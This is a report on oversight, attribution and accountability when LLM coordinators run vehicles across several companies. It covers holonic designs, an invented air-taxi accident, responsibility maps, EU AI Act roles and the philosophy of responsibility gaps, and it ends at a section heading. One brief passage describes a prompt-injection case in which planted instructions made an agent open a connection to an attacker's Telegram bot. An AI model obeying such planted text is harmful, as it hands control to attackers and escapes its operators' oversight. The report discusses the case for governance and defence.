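# Human oversight and accountability when LLM-coordinated autonomous systems act across organisational boundaries

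## The systems and the people answerable for them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It takes instructions in ordinary language and returns text, which can include plans and commands for other software. An LLM acts as a coordinator when it plans a task and assigns the parts to other machines and programs. Researchers have proposed such coordinators for drones, scooters, driverless cars and air taxis, and software companies already sell simpler ones for coding and customer service.

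Human oversight of a coordinator means that people can follow what the system does and can stop or change it in time. Accountability means that an identified party has a duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Both are difficult inside one company, and much more difficult when the vehicles, the coordinating software and the language model belong to different companies, because no single company sees or controls the whole chain of decisions.

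Few of these systems are in use yet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that by mid-2026 businesses rarely connected AI agents to each other on purpose. They define an agent as an LLM with software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. The exceptions were modest: coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel, and systems in which a router agent hands a query to a specialist. In transport, the review *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a group of planning systems that adjusted to outcomes in virtual environments but had no authority over a real network. It recommends that final execution stay with specialist systems and accountable users.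 Questions about oversight therefore arise first at the design stage, where early decisions determine who will be able to see and stop what.

### Systems of systems

Engineers dealt with independently owned systems that work together long before LLMs. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839 defines a system of systems as a set of systems that interact to provide a capability none of them can provide alone. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives this definition with a note, important for accountability, that each constituent system is useful by itself and has its own management, goals and resources.

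Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed an early definition of a system of systems, and SEBoK lists its five characteristics: the components operate independently, their owners manage them independently, they sit in different places, they keep evolving, and together they show behaviour that no component shows alone. Maier emphasised the two kinds of independence; without them, even a very large or complicated machine is an ordinary system. Maier also considered "system of systems" a poor term and suggested "collaborative systems", but the original term stuck.

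According to SEBoK, engineers who combine independently owned systems usually lack a single authority over the whole and rely on agreements between the owners. Each owner changes its own system on its own schedule. Full end-to-end tests are often too expensive or impossible, so data from operations may be the only good measure of how the whole performs. This is a concern for passenger services, because the first real test of a particular combination of systems may be a trip with someone on board.

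SEBoK distinguishes four types by how much the centre controls:

| Type | Purpose of the whole | Management of the whole | Position of each constituent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Specific purposes, set centrally | A central manager | Could run alone, but normally works under the central purpose |
| Acknowledged | Recognised objectives | A designated manager with resources | Keeps its own owner, objectives and funding; changes by agreement |
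| Collaborative | Purposes the members agree on | None; the main players decide together what service to give or refuse | Takes part more or less voluntarily |
| Virtual | None agreed | None | Contributes to large-scale behaviour that nobody directs |

The acknowledged type came last, after Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) found that systems of systems in the US Department of Defense fitted none of the existing categories. These had objectives, management and funding at the level of the whole, like a directed system, but their members kept their autonomy. Dahmann and Baldwin also describe the collaborative type more starkly than SEBoK does, as having no objectives, management, authority, funding or responsibility at the level of the whole. Anyone who hopes to hold a collaborative network to account may therefore find nobody accountable at that level, unless the members appoint someone.

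SEBoK adds that most real cases mix the types and change over time. The label in a contract is therefore weak evidence. Asking who can give orders to whom during a particular task is more useful.

### Holons and holarchies

The four types describe how a whole relates to its members at one level. Real services have several levels. A scooter, for example, belongs to a fleet, and the fleet may serve a larger trip service. Some designers of LLM-based systems describe this nesting in Arthur Koestler's vocabulary. Koestler introduced the word "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), from the Greek *holos* (whole) and *on* (part). A holon is a unit that acts on its own and is also part of a larger unit. A holarchy is a nested arrangement of holons in which each level coordinates the one below without fully controlling it.

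*Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)* (Koestler, 1969) sets out the idea of the holon in numbered propositions, most of them about living things and societies. Organelles, families and nations count as holons. Each has the independence of a whole and the dependence of a part, which Koestler called the "Janus phenomenon" after the two-faced Roman god.

Under these propositions, a holon follows fixed rules, its "canon", and picks a strategy within them to suit circumstances. Signals normally pass one level at a time. A simple command unfolds into detailed action as it moves down. On the way up, filters at every level remove whatever that level treats as noise, and new or unexpected events go to a higher level for a decision. A person at the top of a holarchy therefore sees a summary of summaries and depends on the levels below to detect unexpected events.

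Koestler also described how such an order breaks down. A part may escape control and assert itself at the expense of the whole, as when a fleet ignores an agreed landing sequence. Or the whole may erode the independence of its parts, as when a coordinator overrides an aircraft's own safety limits. The biological analogy is limited because the organs of a body live or die together, while companies in a joint service have separate owners, customers and lawyers. Nothing in Koestler's scheme gives a company a reason to report bad news upward when that costs it money.

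### The LLM-based holonic design

Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*, put an LLM inside every holon to translate between systems from different makers. These systems use different data formats and protocols, and somebody has to write machine-readable descriptions of each by hand before they can work together. Their earlier paper, *Enhancing Holonic Architecture with Natural Language Processing for System of Systems* (2024), used a central language module alongside a smaller one in each holon. They later moved away from the central module because it worked against decentralisation.

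In the 2025 design each holon has three layers.

The reasoning layer contains the LLM. A command-processing component prepares raw input, and a context-management component writes a prompt suited to the type of holon. A decision-making component then produces an action plan and converts it into a syntax the next layer can read.

The communication layer turns the plan into commands, which its execution control issues through the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots. Its resource management monitors and allocates the resources the task needs, and its message routing carries live data and system descriptions between holons.

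The capabilities layer is what the holon can actually do: the services of a car, an aircraft or a charging station.

As an instruction passes through these layers, it changes from a sentence to a plan, then to a formal command, then to a movement. Each change can introduce an error. The sentence a person reads on a screen also differs from the command the machine receives, which matters if that person is supposed to approve the command.

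Holons also differ by job. The supervisor holon monitors resources and coordinates schedules between the whole and its member systems. The planner holon turns the supervisor's broad objectives into specific tasks. Task holons carry out those tasks and adjust them to local conditions. A machine resource holon represents a vehicle or other physical asset, while a human resource holon represents a person and provides that person's interface to the system.

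Ashfaq and colleagues use the example of a trip across a city. A passenger, the human resource holon $c_1$, asks to travel from X to Y. The request reaches the top supervisor, S-SoS, whose LLM restates it in terms of city transport. S-SoS contacts two lower supervisors, S-CS1 and S-CS2, one for each member system, and they negotiate a schedule. The resulting plan, $P_a$, has three tasks in order, $T_{a1}$ (drive), $T_{a2}$ (fly) and $T_{a3}$ (drive). Each task then has its own plan. The sub-plan for $T_{a1}$, $P_{a1}$, splits into smaller tasks $T_{a11}$ and $T_{a12}$, such as driving 50 metres along a certain street. These smaller tasks control a particular car, $m_1$.

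The nesting is meant to let the system react quickly. A task holon can steer around a blocked road without changing the overall plan. The nesting also spreads decisions over every level, and many of them need never reach a level that a person monitors.

*Urban Air Mobility as a System of Systems* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to electric scooters and air taxis. Its supervisor holon also lets people review high-risk actions, and the system automatically takes a fallback action if their approval does not arrive in time.

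Koestler expected the lower levels of a hierarchy to be mechanical and predictable, with most of the flexibility towards the top. This design puts an LLM at every level, including the holons that represent machines, so it gives up that predictability at the lower levels. The supervisor holon is the top-level orchestrator and safety guard, so whoever runs it has a good deal of central control, even though Sadik and colleagues describe adaptation "without centralized control". They don't name an owner for the supervisor in either case study.

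Both papers present conceptual case studies and report no flights, drives or simulations. Ashfaq and colleagues acknowledge this and propose to evaluate their design later in a simulator, measuring scalability, adaptability, resource use, response time and user satisfaction. These measures do not include the number of unsafe plans or whether anyone could reconstruct a decision afterwards. Sadik and colleagues claim better safety and fault tolerance but leave large simulations, real-world testbeds and work with regulators for later. The papers are good evidence of what designers intend, but they do not yet show that the designs work.

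### An invented trip and its accident

The following example is invented. It takes the scooter and air-taxi trip and adds the companies.

A trip company sells journeys across a city and runs the coordinator. A scooter operator and an air-taxi operator each run their own fleet. A model vendor supplies the coordinator's LLM. An operator here is any company that runs one of the systems or the coordinator; European Union law calls an operator that uses an AI system a deployer. A vendor supplies a model, software or a machine to an operator. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. The coordinator arguably has two principals whose interests can differ, the trip company that runs it and the passenger who asked for the ride.

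A passenger books a trip, and the coordinator plans a scooter ride to a vertiport (a landing site for air taxis), a flight to the city centre in an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a second scooter ride to the door. During the flight, a storm blocks the approach to the planned landing site. The coordinator sends a new plan to a dashboard at the trip company, where a controller on duty is supposed to approve such changes, but nobody approves it in time. An automatic fallback then diverts the air taxi to another vertiport, which has closed, and the landing injures the passenger.

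Formally, this is an acknowledged system of systems, because the trip company manages the service as a whole while each fleet keeps its own owner, funding and rules. It is also an example of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, in which several companies run their own agents under one agreed set of rules. During the diversion it looks more like a directed system, at least if the aircraft simply obeys.

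The story leaves the cause of the passenger's injury open. Suppose the fallback instruction named the closed vertiport, although the trip company had already received the closure notice, and the air taxi flew there as instructed. In that case the decision was wrong, but it was carried out correctly. If the instruction was instead to land at the nearest open vertiport, and the air-taxi operator's software looked this up in an old list, the error was in carrying out the decision. The injury is the same in both cases, but the faulty component, the useful records and the repair belong to a different company in each.

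Whether an action counts as a decision or as execution depends on the level being examined. Choosing a landing pad is execution at the level of the trip company's supervisor holon, but a decision at the level of the holon that makes the choice, which has further execution below it. A workable test is whether faithfully carrying out the instruction that crossed the company boundary would have caused the harm. If not, the inquiry starts with the receiver. If so, it starts with the sender, though the receiver may still have to explain why its checks did not reject an unsafe instruction.

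Accidents can also happen when everything works as designed and the design is at fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) contrasts two cases. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, malfunctioned. A software error made it give patients massive overdoses while telling the technician that it had released no radiation. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the flight computer handed control to the pilots, as its designers had planned. The confused crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A fallback that runs on schedule and follows its rule exactly is like the Air France case. The relevant decision may have been made months earlier by whoever wrote the rule.

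### Oversight, attribution, accountability and liability

People often use these four words as if they were one, and the accident shows why they should not.

Oversight concerns whether, before the harm occurred, the controller at the dashboard could understand the new plan and had time to change it. Reid and colleagues describe oversight as visibility that lets the humans responsible for operations interpret what agents do and intervene. A dashboard that nobody can act on does not meet this description, however much information it displays.

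Attribution comes afterwards and means establishing which agent caused the outcome and which principal it was acting for. Sometimes there is no single culprit. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that builds up from many actions, each reasonable by itself and none of them decisive. In the example, a cautious approval rule, a short time limit and a slow update of the vertiport list might each be defensible and still together injure someone.

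Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty.

Each can exist without the others. Investigators might trace the diversion to one line of a fallback rule, then find that no law makes whoever wrote it pay. An insurer might pay the passenger even if nobody ever learns which agent went wrong. A company might settle the claim without explaining what happened. That would satisfy the bank but leave the next passenger at the same risk.

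Reid and colleagues want each agent to have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. That is a sensible minimum. In the example, there would be a named person at the trip company and at each fleet, but this requirement alone would not make anyone answerable for what happened between their agents.

### Three older ideas about responsibility

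Writers on technology were worrying about missing or misplaced responsibility well before LLMs, and three of their ideas fit the air-taxi accident.

The first is the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996, as Elish reports, as one of four barriers to accountability in computing; the others were software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. When many people contribute to a product, it is hard to identify those who played a significant part in its failure. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, whose development involved everyone from several programmers to corporate executives. Those people all worked on one product, whereas the air-taxi accident involves four companies. Each has a reason to blame the next and the right to withhold its records until someone compels it to disclose them.

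The responsibility gap is a different complaint, that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. For ordinary machines, control passes from maker to user according to the instructions for use, whether written or understood. The person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

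The rule fails for machines that learn while in use. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. The building's owner did not instruct the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He also rejects having a human expert check every output. Discussing a system for diagnosing lung cancer, he argues that nobody would need the machine if such an expert were always available.

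The argument also applies to an LLM coordinator, with one change. The model may learn nothing during a trip, but no manual can list what it will propose for every storm and every request. The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody can justly answer for it". Somebody chose to use the machine, and Matthias allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. In the air-taxi case, the responsibility gap is narrower still, because a fallback that follows a written rule is predictable. Any gap would concern the coordinator's new plan, which the aircraft never carried out.

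Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame despite having had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. After Flight 447 crashed, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about icing in the sensors and had begun to replace them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and attention soon turned to the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been switched off.

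Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so it does not show how often the pattern occurs. It concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, more than court judgments. Elish does not claim that the humans were faultless; the pilots of Flight 447 did pull the nose up when they should have pushed it down. But the pattern is easy to recognise in the invented accident. "Nobody approved the plan in time" can easily become "the controller failed to approve the plan in time", which leaves out who set the time limit, who wrote the fallback and how many other requests were on the screen.

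## Mapping who controls which decision

The four companies in the air-taxi accident could have worked out, before carrying any passengers, who controlled the choice of vertiport. A responsibility map is a table for doing this, with a row for each decision and columns that record who has which power over it. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four British regulators, suggests that mapping a system could help to establish responsibility when errors cascade through several agents. The method is untested, but a map takes little work to make and reveals disagreements between companies before anyone gets hurt.

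### Drawing the map

The mapping starts with one complete task, such as a single passenger's trip, and follows it from the request to the last physical movement. It records every point at which a person or a program could have chosen differently. It also includes the standing decisions that people made long before the trip, such as the time limit for approvals, the fallback rule and the choice of language model. These are easy to miss because they may not appear in the trip's records.

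Following data through the system can also reveal missing rows. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends taint tracing for security, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a system's workflows. Using this method to follow the vertiport's closure notice to every place where a company stores it would show that the trip company and the air-taxi operator keep separate lists of open vertiports, and that somebody decides how often to update each one.

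For each decision, record the answers to five questions:

1. Who sets the goal? The trip company may want the journey to continue, while the air-taxi operator wants its aircraft close to the next customer.
2. Who can change the model or the prompt? These are often different companies. The vendor can replace the model, and the trip company writes the instructions and connects the tools.
3. Who can see the action, and how soon? A controller who learns of a diversion after the landing could not have prevented it.
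4. Who can stop it, and what happens then? Switching off the coordinator in mid-flight does not land the aircraft.
5. Who gains from it? The DRCF paper warns that companies may optimise agents for their own objectives, sometimes under partnerships they have not disclosed. A trip company that earns commission on flights has a reason to prefer flying in doubtful weather.

A last column names the owner, the one person who must explain the decision. Each company should fill in its copy alone before they compare. Both companies may claim the same decision, or each may name someone at the other, and drafting the table jointly would probably hide both problems. The map also needs a date, because a software update can immediately make it wrong.

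### Three tiers of governance

How much of the map a company can fill in depends on whose agents its own agents deal with. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. In a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra, for example, agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. Such a company can assign its own staff to every cell of the map.

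Under federated governance, the companies share an agreement that sets obligations and allocates liability, and an infrastructure of common message formats, identity systems and monitoring. They can write this framework together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace can set the terms. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common rules. A trip company that has contracts with its fleets but no common message format or shared monitoring has the agreement without the infrastructure.

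In open environments, no shared authority governs an agent and the counterparts it meets, so it is safest to start by distrusting them. A company can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions. It can also deal with others only through voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as identity registries, but Reid and colleagues describe this infrastructure as largely immature. Most of the map's cells about the other side therefore stay empty, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that.

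The definition applies to pairs of agents, so a single service can contain all three tiers. The trip company's planning and billing agents are under singular governance, its links to the two fleets are federated, and a link to an unknown customer's agent is open. Labelling each link with its tier is therefore more useful than giving the whole service one label.

### How a company misplaces itself

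Systems probably end up in the wrong tier most often because a customer or supplier turns out to be using software instead of a person. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for a human counterpart may look like a single system, but a customer's own agent adds a part the company neither controls nor governs.

Suppose the air-taxi passenger's personal assistant program booked the trip and also answers messages during it. The trip company asks whether the passenger accepts a longer flight to another vertiport, and the assistant replies "yes" in under a second. The company records this as the passenger's consent, but the passenger has not seen the question. If the passenger had logged in and accepted terms that cover such assistants, the exchange would count as federated. Reid and colleagues place unauthenticated customers, and those who cannot be relied on to follow the terms, in the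 open tier.

Some payment companies already show when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the merchant's and cardholder's banks recognise these purchases. A trip company could ask for a similar signal before treating a reply as a person's decision.

A system can also change tier while it is running. The security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent create a new chat connection and use it to answer messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. A map drawn beforehand would not have included the new connection.

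When a vendor runs the model or the agent for a company, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent rather than as separate participants, so buying an LLM does not by itself make a system federated. Agents built into purchased software need more care if they can reach other systems. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines such agents to their own vendor's products by default, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested.

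### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns legal roles, which need not match the practical powers on the map. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge (definition reproduced alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use (definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

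If the trip company built the coordinator around the vendor's LLM and runs it under its own brand, it is both provider and deployer of the coordinator, and the vendor is the provider of the model. If the trip company bought a finished coordinator, it starts as a deployer only. In both cases, the passenger is neither a provider nor a deployer.

A deployer can become a provider later. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways, all involving high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties. A company takes on the provider's obligations if it

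- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the most likely way for a company to become a provider without realising it. If the trip company buys a program that suggests routes and connects it to the air taxis' landing instructions, it may become the provider of a high-risk system even though nobody has altered the model.

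The answer depends largely on the term "safety component". Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties the term to an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety, and excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the international law firm Orrick, notes that systems whose failure would endanger people still qualify. A program that compares fares clearly falls outside this definition, but it is hard to exclude one that decides where an aircraft lands in a storm. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, among the high-risk uses, though a private trip company could still dispute that it runs critical infrastructure.

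When the role passes to a new company, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the first provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the trip company with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

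Anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In the example, this covers the model vendor and perhaps the supplier of the landing-site data. The article exempts tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. It is unclear from the wording how this duty fits with a vendor's ban on high-risk use, so the trip company should settle this in the contract.

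Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies the model itself becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. A trip company that trains an LLM further on its booking records would almost certainly stay far below the threshold. It might still substantially modify the coordinator as a system, and the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

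These rules have a long lead time:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the law firm Cooley. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 25 and the duties on human oversight, so for now the trip company can obtain documents and test access only by contract. But the obligations for general-purpose models, which fall on the model vendor, have applied since August 2025.

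Orrick explains that a coordinator that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 will not have to meet the stand-alone requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. This is a practical reason to record who can change the model or prompt and when they last did. Different rules may apply to the scooter if it counts as machinery. The July regulation took machinery out of most of the high-risk regime, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes how the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

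### Two ways of naming responsible people

The Act assigns its roles mostly to companies, but the last column of the map must name a person. IMDA's framework and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offer different ways to choose that person.

IMDA's framework divides responsibilities by team. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and set limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report problems. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

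One of IMDA's case studies describes how PwC Singapore divided these responsibilities for agents that draft internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use and suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the application and watch for changes to the model, and subject specialists approve each text before anyone relies on it. This task is much easier to oversee than landing an aircraft, because a draft can wait until a specialist has read it.

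The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a model provider must define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In ordinary risk management, an owner manages the risk, and support staff help the owner and monitor the risk. A board or committee oversees them, and assurance is an independent check that the arrangements work. The code also requires the provider to give the people who hold these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

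Singapore's method is easier to start with because the teams already exist, but apart from security testing, none of its four groups has the job of independently checking the others. The EU code makes that a separate job, and its rule on resources is a useful test of whether a named owner can act. But the code concerns systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, so in the example it could bind only the model vendor and would not cover a bad landing. The trip company could still use its existing teams to identify owners, as in Singapore's method, and the EU code's four responsibilities to check that nobody audits their own rule.

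Neither method makes anyone responsible for what happens between companies. IMDA comes closer. It advises companies to set out obligations in contracts with outside parties, ask for logs of tool calls and access, and limit what the agent may do if a vendor cannot provide such features.

### The map for the air-taxi trip

The map below fills in details that the story left open. It assumes the air-taxi operator has a control room that can override the aircraft.

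| Decision | Sets the goal | Can change the model, prompt or rule | Can see it | Can stop it | Gains from it | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the scooter | Scooter operator | Scooter operator | Scooter operator | Scooter operator | Scooter operator | Scooter fleet manager |
| Plan the trip | Passenger and trip company | Trip company (prompt), vendor (model) | Trip company; each fleet sees its own leg | Trip company; passenger before departure | Trip company and fleets | Trip company's head of planning |
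| Release a new version of the LLM | Vendor | Vendor | Trip company, if the vendor gives notice | Trip company, if it can keep the old version | Vendor | Vendor's product manager; nobody at the trip company |
| Propose a new plan in a storm | Trip company | Trip company (prompt), vendor (model) | Controller on duty | Controller, within the time limit | Trip company | Trip company's operations manager |
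| Start the fallback | Trip company | Trip company | Trip company and air-taxi operator | Air-taxi control room | Trip company, which needs fewer controllers | Trip company's operations manager |
| Choose the landing site | Trip company and air-taxi operator | Both | Air-taxi operator; trip company sees the result | Air-taxi control room | Air-taxi operator | Managers at both companies |
| Update the lists of open vertiports | Each company for its own list | Each company | Only the company that keeps the list | Each company | Nobody directly | A data manager at each company |
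| Check that these rules work together | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody sees all of them | Nobody | Passenger | Nobody |

The scooter row is an example of a row without problems. The vertiport lists have owners, but nobody earns anything by keeping them current, so they are likely to be neglected. The storm plan also has an owner, but it is unclear whether the controller has enough time.

The trip company's operations manager owns the fallback and is accountable for the diversion, but once it begins, only the air-taxi control room can countermand it. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have authority to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw its tools, roll back staged actions or switch to manual control. Giving the operations manager a stop button would formally meet that requirement, but it would create a new danger by letting a distant office interrupt a landing. It seems safer to split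 the fallback's row, making the operations manager accountable for the written rule and the air-taxi operator accountable for each use of it.

Two companies control the choice of landing site, which may not add safety because each may rely on the other to check it. The trip company assumes that the aircraft will reject a closed site, and the air-taxi operator assumes that somebody checked the instruction before sending it. A common message format may not reveal the problem because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side. "Available" might mean open for business to one company and unoccupied to the other. The companies need to define the word and treat proposing a site and rejecting an unsafe one as separate decisions, each with a single owner.

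The last row has no owner because nobody decided how the rules should combine. This can happen even within one company. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents follow their instructions, but the customer's complaint remains unresolved.

The gap is wider between companies. If several trip companies react to the same storm by sending their aircraft to the nearest open vertiport, each choice is sensible on its own, but the vertiport runs out of space. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern among shopping agents that all switch to one seller after a small price cut. They suggest joint testing, incident reports shared among participants, and monitoring across all the agents at once, but somebody has to run these measures. The trip company is the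 natural candidate for a single trip, since it manages the whole service. For a crowded vertiport, it might be the vertiport's operator or a public authority, but neither appears on any of the four companies' maps.

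## Whether one party can answer for every outcome

The last row of the responsibility map has no owner. Assigning one would be the simplest remedy, but philosophers disagree about whether that would be fair. Matthias thought that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause, while several of his critics think there are plenty of people to hold responsible.

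### Too few responsible parties, or too many

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers on responsibility gaps into three groups: those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is among the optimists and holds that existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further and denies that technology creates any gap.

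Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a responsibility gap with the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the problem of many hands with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how responsible each of them was.

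Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that several people must almost always answer for a harm caused by AI. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best. In an accident with a driverless lorry, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users might all have to answer, so Kiener describes an "abundance" of responsibility that is hard to manage in practice. Kiener concedes that the argument is not conclusive, but presents it as the best explanation of what we expect from the lorry driver.

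The air-taxi accident fits this account fairly well. But many parties can meet the standard of having caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it, so a passenger may receive apologies from twenty of them and still not learn who will change the rule.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four problems: missing blame, missing moral accountability, missing public accountability, and people's failure to take up their duties in advance. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of agents, sets out to address the problems of blame and public accountability. Good records can help with both, but they do little when people don't know they have a duty.

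### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove when responsibility can be fully allocated and when it cannot. In their model, people and AI agents influence one another, and each member of the group receives a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They require the shares to obey four axioms:

1. Attributability: a member can have a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
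2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The model measures an agent's autonomy in two main ways. Executive autonomy, $\alpha^X$, is the probability that the agent acts outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, $\alpha^E$, is the proportion of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that would remain if the supervisor's beliefs were known. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if the two are unrelated. The agent's compound autonomy is the product $\alpha^X \times \alpha^E$. For example, a coordinator with executive autonomy of 0.8 and epistemic autonomy of 0.75 has a compound autonomy of 0.6.

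The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The coordinator and the controller form such a loop if the coordinator proposes a plan, the controller objects and the coordinator revises it. $|C_{min}|$ is the number of members in the smallest such loop, counting people and AI agents alike. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no set of shares can satisfy all four axioms if

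$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{|C_{min}|}$$

In the proof, each member of the loop has to predict an agent it cannot fully see into, so its foreseeability, and therefore its share, is at most $1 - \Lambda$. Some outcomes depend only on the loop, and attributability excludes everyone outside it from a share in them. The shares for such an outcome therefore total at most $|C_{min}| \times (1 - \Lambda)$, and completeness fails when this product is below 1.

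For the loop of controller and coordinator, the threshold is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. A coordinator with a compound autonomy of 0.6 exceeds it. Each member can take a share of at most 0.4, for a total of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to nobody. The coordinator's plan could instead go to the air-taxi operator's dispatch program, which reports to the controller, who instructs the coordinator. This loop has three members, so its threshold is $1 - 1/3$, or about 0.667. With the same autonomy of 0.6, the three shares can total up to 1.2, and the contradiction disappears. If both loops exist, the smaller one sets the threshold.

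### Weaknesses of the theorem

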